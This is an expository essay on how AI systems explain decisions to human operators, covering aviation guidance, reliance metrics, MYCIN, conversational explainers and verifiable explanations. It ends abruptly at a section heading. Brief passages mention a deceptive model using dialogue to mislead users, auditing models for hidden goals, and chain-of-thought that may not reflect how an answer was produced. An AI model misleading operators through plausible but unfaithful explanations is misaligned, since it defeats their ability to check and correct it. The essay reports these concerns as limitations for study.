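# Explaining AI decisions to human operators: dialogue, verification and their limits

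## What it means for an AI to explain itself to an operator

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to explain to people how a system arrives at its outputs. Machine learning made this problem pressing. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so they can usually trace an output back to the rule that produced it. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and even the people who trained it have trouble telling from its parameters why it produced a particular output. Many people who depend on such systems did not train them. Among them are operators, who use an AI's output to act in a live task and can accept or reject it. An operator might be an air traffic controller, a clinician looking at a scan, an intelligence analyst or a supervisor of software agents.

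Designers can build a system that gives the operator an opaque conclusion, meaning one without grounds the operator could examine. They can also have it give reasons or answer questions. Researchers disagree about which is worth having. Some favour dialogue, some want explanations that let the operator check the answer, and others would rather rely on a system's test results than on explanations. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "explanation" and from measures of success that do not measure what they are meant to.

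### Who is asking

A developer who asks why a system gave some output usually wants to repair the system. The developer has time to examine thousands of outputs together and welcomes detail about how the model works internally. Someone affected by the decision, such as a patient whom a hospital's software has ranked low for a bed, tends to hear of it afterwards and wants to know whether the ranking was fair and whether to contest it. An operator must decide immediately whether to accept one particular output, reject it or ask for more information. Even an excellent description of how the model behaves on average may not help with that choice.

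In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give a human "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable moment. It then distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience, neither of which includes passengers. Operational explainability is for end users such as flight crew, controllers and maintenance engineers. According to EASA, they want help understanding the system's actions and anticipating the next one, and some basis for trusting it. Development explainability is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who certify it and accident investigators. They want close detail on its inner workings, to find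 errors and bias and to learn where the model stops being dependable.

The definition sets two requirements, and an explanation can meet one without meeting the other. It must contain information about how the system produces its results, and EASA counts it as relevant only if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. For a controller, that assessment depends mostly on the traffic. An exact account of the computation could therefore add nothing to what the controller knows about the traffic, while a few figures about the traffic could be enough to assess the decision without explaining how the system reached it.

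This vocabulary is guidance and not yet law. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, the third issue keeps the division between operational and development explainability.

Operators may not always want explanations in the moment. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. They asked each to imagine a busy sector in which an AI detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. They then asked about eleven goals for which a controller might want an explanation. All eight wanted one for writing a report, and seven for communicating the decision to a supervisor. Six reported a strong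 need when the goal was to learn from the AI, or to see why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Controllers were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. Eight interviews about a hypothetical scenario cannot settle much, but the most widely shared need was for work done after the decision, when a controller's needs are much closer to an investigator's.

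### The same advice in different forms

In a hypothetical case, two aircraft are approaching one runway. Aircraft A is 300 seconds away and aircraft B is 360 seconds away, but the required gap between them is 90 seconds. An AI advises the controller to delay B by 30 seconds. The controller still decides and gives the instruction, which would put the system at EASA's Level 1B, assistance in choosing a decision or action. EASA's examples at that level include a tool that improves the final approach sequence.

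| Form | What the controller receives |
|---|---|
| Opaque conclusion | Delay B by 30 seconds. |
| Feature attribution | Contributions to the 30-second delay: B's arrival time 30, A's arrival time 0, required gap 0. |
| Counterfactual explanation | If B were 390 seconds from the runway, the advice would be no delay. |
| Contrastive explanation | Why delay B rather than A? Delaying A by 30 seconds would cut the gap to 30. |
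| Rationale | B is following A too closely. A short delay to B restores the spacing and leaves A's approach alone. |
| Figures for a check | A 300, B 360, required gap 90. Gap now 60; gap after the delay 90. |

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to an output. Many attribution methods take the difference between the actual output and the output in a reference case, and divide it among the inputs. In the table, the reference case has B at 390 seconds and everything else unchanged, so B's arrival time gets the full 30 and the other inputs get zero. If the reference case instead had both aircraft where they are and a required gap of 60 seconds, the required gap would get the full 30. Both sets of scores are correct, but a controller can hardly use either without knowing the reference case.

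ARTIMATION, a European research project, showed air traffic controllers bar charts of the factors behind predicted take-off delays, with red bars for factors that lengthened the delay and green bars for those that shortened it. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers preferred one of the three attribution methods tested but criticised all three, because the charts did not show why the selected factors mattered operationally.

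A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. It shows where the advice stops applying. The rule behind this example would still call for a one-second delay if B were at 389 seconds. The explanation need not reveal the rule, although a controller could guess it in a case this small.

Contrastive explanations answer the question "why this rather than that?", where "that" is normally an alternative the operator already has in mind. The designers of a fixed display have to guess which alternative that is, but if the system takes questions, the operator can name it.

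A rationale is an argument for an output, written in ordinary language. It is the easiest form of explanation to read, and language models have made it very easy to produce. These models also write out text as working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, often reads like a rationale, but it may not record what produced the answer.

The bottom row of the table gives the controller the information needed for verification, which means checking whether a particular output is correct with less work than solving the task from scratch. It doesn't describe the system at all. B would arrive 60 seconds after A, which is 30 seconds short of the requirement, so a 30-second delay makes up the shortfall. Verification saves almost no work here, because the whole problem is a subtraction. With a dozen aircraft it could save a lot, because finding a good landing order takes much more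 work than comparing each gap in a proposed order with the requirement.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

Suppose the system in the runway example never calculates the gap between aircraft. It has learned from past traffic that controllers tend to delay the second aircraft of a close pair by 30 seconds, so it outputs 30 seconds for every such pair. A language model attached to it then writes that B would land 60 seconds behind A, 30 seconds less than required. The figures and the advice are correct, and any controller would find the reasoning sound, but the rationale is a false account of how the system produced the advice. If the required gap were 120 seconds, B would need a delay of 60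 seconds and the system would still output 30. A controller who thought the rationale described the system would have no reason to expect this mistake.

A faithful explanation of the same system's output would be that it gave 30 seconds because close pairs in the training data mostly got 30 seconds. Controllers would rightly think this a poor reason for spacing aircraft, which is why it would be worth knowing. Other faithful explanations are implausible because people can't understand them. A complete printout of a network's parameters describes the computation perfectly but means nothing to a controller.

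Fennedy and colleagues draw a related distinction between transparency and explainability. A conflict-detection tool that reveals an algorithm too complex for controllers to follow is transparent but not explainable. A tool that reports that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, but hides its internal logic, is explainable but not transparent. The second tool's message is informative, and a controller may be able to confirm it on the radar, but it describes the flight paths rather than the tool's reasoning. Its faithfulness comes into question only when somebody presents it as the reason the tool raised the alarm.

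A rationale can be unfaithful without anyone intending to deceive, because ordinary ways of producing rationales do not ensure faithfulness. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. For the condition with explanations in ordinary language, the researchers gave ChatGPT the review and a verdict and asked it to explain in under 50 words why the review was genuine or deceptive. The explanations may well have been good arguments, but nothing in the procedure tied them to how any system had reached the verdict.

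Readers do not reliably catch flawed explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. An explanation can also be wrong when the output is right, and vice versa. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, describes work by Morrison and colleagues that extends the usual measures to cover both mismatches. An operator can therefore misjudge the advice, the argument for it, or whether that argument is the one the system used.

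### Measuring reliance

A useful explanation should affect which of the AI's outputs an operator accepts. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

Counting these over all cases has a weakness. An operator who was going to give the right answer anyway, and then receives the same answer from the AI, scores as relying appropriately without having judged the advice at all. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023. The person first decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again, and the researcher looks only at cases where the first decision and the advice differ in correctness. Two ratios come out of this, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* reproduces. In words:

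Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right in which the person's final decision was right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the final decision was right, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations, and the table below adapts their scheme. The ratios exclude four of the combinations.

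| Person at first | AI | Final decision | Count over all cases | Place in the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | none |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | none |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | lowers RAIR |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | raises RAIR |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | lowers RSR |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | raises RSR |
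| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | none |
| right | right | right | appropriate | none |

An invented operator, Ruth, works through 20 yes-or-no cases and at first disagrees with the AI in every one. In 10 of them the AI is right, and she switches to its answer in 6, so her RAIR is 0.6. In the other 10 she is right, and she keeps her answer in 2, so her RSR is 0.2. The RAIR alone doesn't show that she gives up correct answers more often (8 times in 10) than wrong ones (6 times in 10). If she had switched at random 70% of the time, her RAIR would on average have been 0.7 and her RSR 0.3, both higher than her actual scores.

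Ruth and the AI also fall short of complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Each is right in 10 of the 20 cases alone, but together they are right in only 8.

None of this would be visible from Ruth's rate of agreement with the AI alone. She agrees with it in 14 cases, 6 where it is right and 8 where it is wrong. Omar, who is also invented, faces the same 20 disagreements and switches to the AI's answer in all 10 cases where it is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong. He also agrees with it 14 times, but his RAIR is 1.0, his RSR is 0.6, and he is right in 16 of the 20 cases. The share of decisions changed after seeing the advice is also 14 in 20 for both. Researchers still often report these rates. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 8 used the rate of agreement, 8 the rate of switching, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR.

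Stated trust is an even less direct measure of whether an explanation has worked. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. People can distrust a system but use it because they have to, or trust it because its output tends to match what they already think. The paper also cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less.

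Trust questionnaires predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on the system more also followed its advice more, with a correlation of 0.425. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would only have predicted agreement, which doesn't distinguish Ruth from Omar. Participants who said they would rely on the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. This suggests that a designer who tries to maximise trust scores might discourage people from looking at the evidence.

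Studies need to report both RAIR and RSR, because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this with explanations that included examples. RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with feature-based explanations alone, a very wide interval that leaves the size of the benefit unclear. RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation, a drop that reporting only RAIR would have hidden.

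Pooled scores for appropriate reliance carry a similar risk. If an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, an operator who accepts all its advice scores 80, so any change that makes a hesitant operator more compliant is likely to look like an improvement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations in ordinary language raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

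RAIR and RSR can be measured only if the operator makes a first decision before seeing the advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Plenty of live work does not allow this, because the controller may see the two aircraft and the advice to delay B at the same time. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, mostly crowd workers and other lay people. The ratios also weight every case equally, so an unnecessary 30-second delay counts as much as a loss of separation between two aircraft.

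## The case for explanation as dialogue

A written explanation is finished before its author knows what the operator will be unsure about. Three controllers might receive the same advice to delay aircraft B by 30 seconds. One may want to know why B should slow down at all. Another can see that the two aircraft are too close but wonders why aircraft A goes first. The third has just heard over the radio that B is carrying a sick passenger. A display with enough information for all three would take too long to read. People who favour dialogue conclude that an AI should state its advice briefly and then answer questions about it. Developers have built such systems since the 1970s.

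### MYCIN and the "Greek Oracle"

Stanford researchers developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the researchers had obtained from experts. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premises were definitely true. For example, one rule was that if an organism's Gram stain is negative and its shape is round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, MYCIN tried the rules that could be used to identify one. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, MYCIN made finding that fact a new goal and pursued it by trying other rules or asking the physician.

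MYCIN could explain its questions by tracing this chain of goals. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how the program recorded every goal in a "history tree", along with the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. In a session reproduced in the paper, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is using. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch such an organism in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves one goal up the tree, and MYCIN replies that it needs the category to identify the organism.

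HOW moves down the tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it gives the number of the rule and the strength of its evidence, 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for the alternative. When asked how it established the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question, so a physician who typed the wrong stain result could find the mistake. The answers are also faithful because MYCIN prints the rules it actually ran, which a neural network can't do because it has no such rules.

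WHY began as a debugging command. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's developers, the command displayed the current rule in LISP, a programming language, until the team realised that an English translation would be useful to physicians. A 1973 essay by Gorry encouraged them further. His group at MIT had written a program that made good decisions about acute kidney failure. He nevertheless argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it had to identify the facts and steps behind its deductions so that the experts could correct them. MYCIN's developers added that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on a consultant's advice, so they have to understand it.

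In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked 14th, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were very accurate.

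The survey doesn't quite support this. No human consultant meets the standard of "never", so the low rating may only show that the physicians were realistic. Nobody asked them to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did. The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, of whom 41% replied. The results are good evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, but they don't show how much accuracy the physicians would have given up to get them.

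In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) partly blamed the poor uptake of diagnostic programs on early developers, themselves included, who had expected physicians to use the programs like an oracle, asking a question and receiving a pronouncement. Miller and Masarie had both worked on INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), as their attempt to replace the oracle with a "much more interactive and user-controlled approach".

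INTERNIST-1's weaknesses show why user control mattered. Randolph Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, recalls a 1982 evaluation on difficult published cases. The program performed impressively but could not fully represent how an illness had developed. A patient with appendicitis might first have pain around the navel, then pain in the lower right abdomen hours later, then a fever. A patient with Crohn's disease might have had the lower right pain and the fever for a long time before any pain around the navel. A physician who knew the order of events had no way to enter it, so the two cases as entered differed only in whether the pain was acute or chronic.

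A physician can steer a program without ever asking it for a reason, so user control and explanation are different things. The "Greek Oracle" critique provides another reason for dialogue, which is that the operator often has information the system lacks.

### What people want to know when they ask why

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller broadened the case. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* he drew on the social sciences to argue that the explanations people give one another are contrastive, selective and social.

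Even a plain "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?", and MYCIN could handle some questions of this kind. A physician could ask why it had ruled out streptococcus. Scott and colleagues explain that a reasonable answer was to report what had kept the program from using the rules that would have identified streptococcus.

In the runway example, the controller asks, "Why not delay A?" A fixed display would answer that delaying A by 30 seconds would cut the gap to 30 seconds. This is true but probably doesn't address what the controller meant, since a controller who asks about delaying A is likely to be thinking of letting B land first. B would then land at 360 seconds and A could not land until 450, 150 seconds later than planned. The useful answer is therefore that A would have to be delayed by 150 seconds, but B by only 30. If the system has misread the question, the controller can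 say so, and the second answer will be right.

Explanations have to be selective because a full account of the causes of anything would be endless. It is difficult to select what a particular listener lacks. In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced an AI tool that recommends what support a jobseeker should get. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) reports that the tool shows caseworkers ten factors that influenced each recommendation but doesn't explain how they contributed. One caseworker told interviewers that it is sometimes impossible to understand what tips the scale when the answer is no. The tool makes the same kind of selection whatever the caseworker wants to know.

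Berman also studied how people explain their judgements to each other, both in medical conversations and in an experiment with lay people. He found that they often give an argument but leave out one or more of its premises. A controller might tell a colleague that B is only 60 seconds behind A, without adding that the required gap is 90, because the colleague knows that. The controller can be just as brief with a trainee, who can ask about the requirement if they don't know it. The writer of a fixed text has to spell it out for everybody or leave the trainee puzzled. Berman then generated abbreviated arguments of this kind from generalised linear models, which base their predictions on a weighted sum of the inputs. Orthopaedic surgeons at a design workshop found the arguments informative and could interpret them correctly.

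The social part of the argument is that a good explanation depends on who is asking and on what the two parties have already said to each other. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that MYCIN "had no sense of dialogue", so users had to specify each question in full, as if it were the first. The developers also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew or on the earlier discussion. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype to deal with part of this problem. It rated medical concepts for complexity and importance, and used the ratings to fit its explanations to the user's expertise.

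### Common ground

Partners in a task rely on common ground, the things each of them knows and knows the other knows. They leave much of it unstated, which saves time as long as both are right about what they share. The team argument for dialogue is that questions expose where they are wrong.

Suppose the controller has heard the system compare a 30-second delay for B with a 150-second delay for A, and asks what the comparison assumes. The system answers that it counts a second of delay as equally bad for either aircraft. The controller knows about the sick passenger on B and does not accept this. Until then, the system had not stated its assumption, and the controller had not mentioned assuming that the system had information about the passenger.

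The system can also correct the controller. Suppose the controller proposes to land B first and hold A for 150 seconds. The system is tracking a third aircraft, C, due at 480 seconds. If A lands at 450, C has to wait until 540, which adds 60 seconds of delay that the controller had not considered. Landing B first may still be right, but the controller now knows that it delays the other aircraft by 210 seconds in total. Even a good reason for the original advice would not have included the passenger or, perhaps, the third aircraft.

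This example depends on a controller who thinks to ask what the comparison assumes. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted systems that would point out such assumptions without being asked. In November 2023 it invited proposals for a project called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT), as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue* (2023). DARPA worried that natural language makes AI so easy to use that military staff may follow its recommendations uncritically. The "friction" in the name refers to deliberately interrupting that ease of use.

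FACT called for algorithms that would shape a conversation between a person and an AI. The algorithms would work out both parties' assumptions, views and intentions from the dialogue history, assess the consequences of possible actions, and raise hidden costs and assumptions for critical analysis. DARPA planned 18 months of work, with algorithm development and feasibility studies first, then a detailed evaluation of prototypes in a military application such as mission planning or reconnaissance.

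The announcement shows that DARPA saw a gap in 2023, when by its account no system used dialogue in this way, but it is not evidence that friction leads to better decisions. Every interruption also takes time, and a controller with B six minutes from the runway has time for very few. A designer would have to select which assumptions are worth raising, and would do so before the operator has asked anything.

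### From a question to a reply

A conversational explainer has to turn an ordinary sentence into something a computer can run. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this for models that classify rows of a table. In the main example, each row is a person, the columns hold measurements such as age and blood glucose, and the model predicts who has diabetes. A user might ask how decreasing glucose by ten would change the likelihood of the disease in men over twenty.

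1. A language model recognises what the user needs by translating the question into a small formal language. Here the translation tells the system to select the men over twenty, lower their glucose by ten and compute the likelihood of disease.
2. The system runs these commands. For a what-if question it runs the diabetes model again on the altered data. For a question about why the model made a prediction it calls a feature attribution method, and for a question about how to change the prediction it generates counterfactual explanations.
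3. It puts the results into prepared sentences. The language model does not write the reply, so it cannot invent a figure.
4. If the user then asks about raising glucose "for that group of men", the system looks back through the conversation for the last group selected.

Attribution methods often disagree, so TalkToModel tests several on the case in question. It takes the *k* inputs that a method ranks highest, adds small random noise to them *N* times, and records how far the model's prediction *f*(*x*) moves on average:

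Score(*k*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with noise on the top *k* inputs)|

It adds up the scores for each *k* from 1 to half the number of inputs, and normally uses the method with the highest total. If adding noise to glucose changes the predicted probability by 0.08 and adding noise to age changes it by 0.02, a method that ranks glucose first scores higher at *k* = 1 than one that ranks age first. The test favours methods that pick out inputs the model is sensitive to near this case, but it does not show how the model combined those inputs.

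Translation is the weak point. On test questions about the diabetes data, the best version matched the reference translation exactly 76.8% of the time, but only 51.2% of the time when the question's structure was absent from its training examples. The language models were small by today's standards, but any translator can make this kind of mistake, which is dangerous because the user receives a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel's replies offer some protection by restating the group and the change they refer to. MYCIN similarly printed its interpretation of each WHY before answering.

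Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard that offers similar analyses. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with one tool and five similar ones with the other, with "could not determine" as an option.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
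|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

Health workers correctly answered about 79% of all the questions they faced with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Much of the difference came from the trouble people had finding information. Two questions about the most important inputs for a particular prediction accounted for 47.4% of health workers' mistakes with the dashboard. To answer them there, participants had to open the right tab, select the right case and rank the inputs, whereas with TalkToModel they only had to ask.

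Finding an answer quickly matters to an operator, but the questions were about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain prediction, and nobody had to decide whether to accept the prediction. Later experiments comparing conversation with dashboards have examined whether conversation improves that decision. The participants' preferences also varied more than their scores. Of the health workers, 73.3% said they would be more likely to use the conversational tool in future, but only 7 of the 13 trained participants agreed, although none of them had made a mistake with it. One of them wrote that he or she would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

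Dialogue also lets an operator test a system with questions its designers never anticipated, but only if the replies come from the system itself, as they do in TalkToModel. Take again the runway system that has merely learned to output 30 seconds for every close pair, and suppose the controller asks what it would advise if the required gap were 120. An explainer that runs the system again will report 30, which exposes the fault. A language model that composes its own answer could easily write 60, which is correct for the traffic but isn't what the system would advise.

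### A partner that tracks what its user understands

TalkToModel answers only when asked, and an operator who misunderstands a system may not know what to ask. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the language model take more of the initiative. It would explain itself over several turns, offer clarifications nobody has requested, and keep a representation of what its user knows and has misunderstood. This representation could be simply the record of the conversation or an explicit map of the user's knowledge. The user is supposed to develop a better understanding of the model at the same time.

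They argue that a model with no information about its user has to either guess what to explain or explain everything. Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program talks with a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The program introduces a concept no human player has, sets puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and uses the player's answers to decide what to explain next.

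Kim and colleagues value the user's understanding in itself, because people risk falling behind increasingly capable systems. Their proposal therefore offers an operator more after the shift than during it. It suits the goal of learning from the AI, which mattered to most of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed. It also includes a sensible test of understanding, which is whether the user can predict what the model will do in new cases. A controller who understood the runway adviser could predict its advice for ten new pairs of aircraft, including the ones it would get wrong.

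The paper acknowledges that the method relies on a cooperative model, and that a deceptive one could use the conversation to mislead. Even an honest conversation may miss important behaviour. The paper therefore says that methods that inspect a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. It also suggests combining the two approaches, with researchers questioning a model while they alter its internals and comparing its explanations with what they see.

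Models also often can't accurately explain their own behavior. In the paper's example, a model may handle long inputs badly but be unable to tell its user. MYCIN could retrieve its reasons from the history tree, but a language model has no comparable record. Kim and colleagues suggest that the user and model could work out the answer together, with the user posing test cases and both looking for a pattern in the results. This takes a lot of effort from the user and would be hard to do while traffic is arriving.

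The model's picture of its user can change the model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. It also makes the method hard to evaluate. The user's replies are part of the method, so two people who start from the same question can get quite different explanations, and researchers have trouble repeating an experiment or isolating what made a difference. The paper proposes using language models as cheap stand-ins for users during development, though teaching real people remains the goal. Because a conversation doesn't produce a fixed explanation that others could inspect, the paper also proposes that the model write a summary at the end, which the user can check and correct like the minutes of a meeting.

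## The case for explanations that let operators check the answer

The controller still has to decide whether to delay aircraft B, however well the system answers questions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think it matters much less for this purpose whether the explanation describes the system's reasoning.

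They compare two explanations that highlight text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which confirms the answer. In the second, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can only discover this by reading the whole review, which was the original task.

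### Certificates and the maze

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose somebody wants to know whether some of the numbers in a list of 30 add up to exactly 1,000. There are more than a billion possible selections, and no known method stays fast on all such problems as the lists grow. But if a program produces a selection that works, anyone can confirm it with at most 29 additions. Computer scientists call that selection a certificate, meaning evidence that lets others confirm a "yes" quickly. Fok and Weld compare such problems with a maze.

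Finding a way through a large maze is slow. If an AI draws a path from the start to an exit, a person only has to follow the line and see that it never crosses a wall. This check works however the AI found the path, even if it guessed.

A legal path proves that the exit can be reached, but a path through a wall doesn't prove that it can't, because there may be another path. In that case the person learns that the explanation is bad, but still has to solve the maze to find out whether the exit can be reached.

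When an AI interprets medical images, its explanations are more likely to reveal a mistake than to confirm an answer. If it diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect such explanations to help only occasionally. Wrong answers often come with credible highlights, and an answer can be right even when its explanation is wrong, so the radiologist still has to read the scan.

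A small change to the question can leave people unable to check the answer. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the one nearest the start. A drawn path to that exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not help people, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. The second conjecture looks too optimistic, because a person can compare the lengths of three legal paths but cannot easily tell whether the AI has missed a shorter one.

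Choosing the order in which aircraft land raises the same difficulty. Twelve aircraft can land in 479,001,600 different orders. If the system proposes one, with landing times, the controller can compare the 11 gaps between landings with the required gaps. This confirms that the order is acceptable if the times are right. It doesn't show that the order causes the least delay, so the controller has to take that on trust.

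### Checking the runway advice

In the two-aircraft example, the advised delay would move B's landing from 360 seconds to 390. The controller subtracts A's landing time of 300 seconds and confirms that the gap is the required 90 seconds.

The check works even for the system that has learned to output 30 seconds for every close pair. If the required gap were 120 seconds, an operator doing the same subtraction would find the mistake. This is why Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for an isolated decision.

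Now suppose the system has the wrong speed for B. B is 18 nautical miles away, and the system calculates that at 180 knots it will arrive in 360 seconds. B is actually flying at 200 knots and will arrive in 324 seconds. A 30-second delay would bring it in at 354 seconds, only 54 seconds behind A. The controller's subtraction still gives 90 seconds, because it uses the 360 calculated from the wrong speed.

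The maze doesn't have this problem because its walls are on the screen. In live work, operators can check only the parts of an answer that they can compare with independent information. A controller could catch this mistake by looking at B's speed on the radar, but not by just repeating the arithmetic. Software could do the arithmetic anyway, and a sensible designer would have it reject any advice that failed. The controller's check is most useful when it uses information the software doesn't have.

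### Is the theory circular?

Fok and Weld sorted 29 study-task pairs from earlier research by whether the explanations allowed verification. In 21 pairs they did not, and people working with the AI did not achieve complementary performance. Three pairs were ambiguous. The other five allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. The chance of picking exactly those five at random from the 26 clear pairs is 1 in 65,780.

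The main worry is therefore hindsight rather than luck. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already known, and it is easier to see how an explanation could have allowed verification after learning that it worked. The theory isn't circular, because verifiability can sometimes be judged without knowing the results. Anyone can see, for example, that a drawn path makes a maze easier to check. But hindsight could still affect the classification of less obvious cases. The classification would be more convincing if people who had not seen the results had done it.

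Half of the theory follows almost from arithmetic. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI is right, accepts its correct answers and solves the remaining cases alone. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person is right in a share *h* whether or not the AI is, their expected accuracy together is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right only 10% of the time. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 82% with its help, and Blake improves from 50% to 55%. Reliable verification produces complementary performance unless one partner is perfect or useless, so the five successes are unsurprising. Fok and Weld's claim that explanations without verification do not help is more contentious, because it rests on the 21 failures, and an experiment can fail for many other reasons, such as a badly designed display.

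There is some evidence against this half. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI helped people judge whether a text was deceptive or whether it was positive or negative. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, although a reader can seldom confirm from a text alone that its writer was lying. This is compatible with the pattern Fok and Weld found, because people can do better with an explanation than without one and still do worse than the AI alone. But it suggests that "only" is too strong. An explanation can also help by drawing attention to something in the text that the reader then weighs.

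Researchers could also avoid circularity by measuring verifiability separately. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for language models' justifications. Raters judge whether an answer is correct, either from the question and answer alone or with the justification as well. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judgement made without the justification was right. They then calculate the percentage of judgements made with the justification that were correct in each group, and average the four percentages. A rater who accepts every answer scores 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 50%. If the model is right on 90% of questions, the same rater would score 90% on a simple count of correct judgements.

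Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters, but they also tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements in 152, so it is not evidence that the justifications did harm, but they did not appear to help either. These students could apparently check the answers about as well on their own.

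### When a check is worth making

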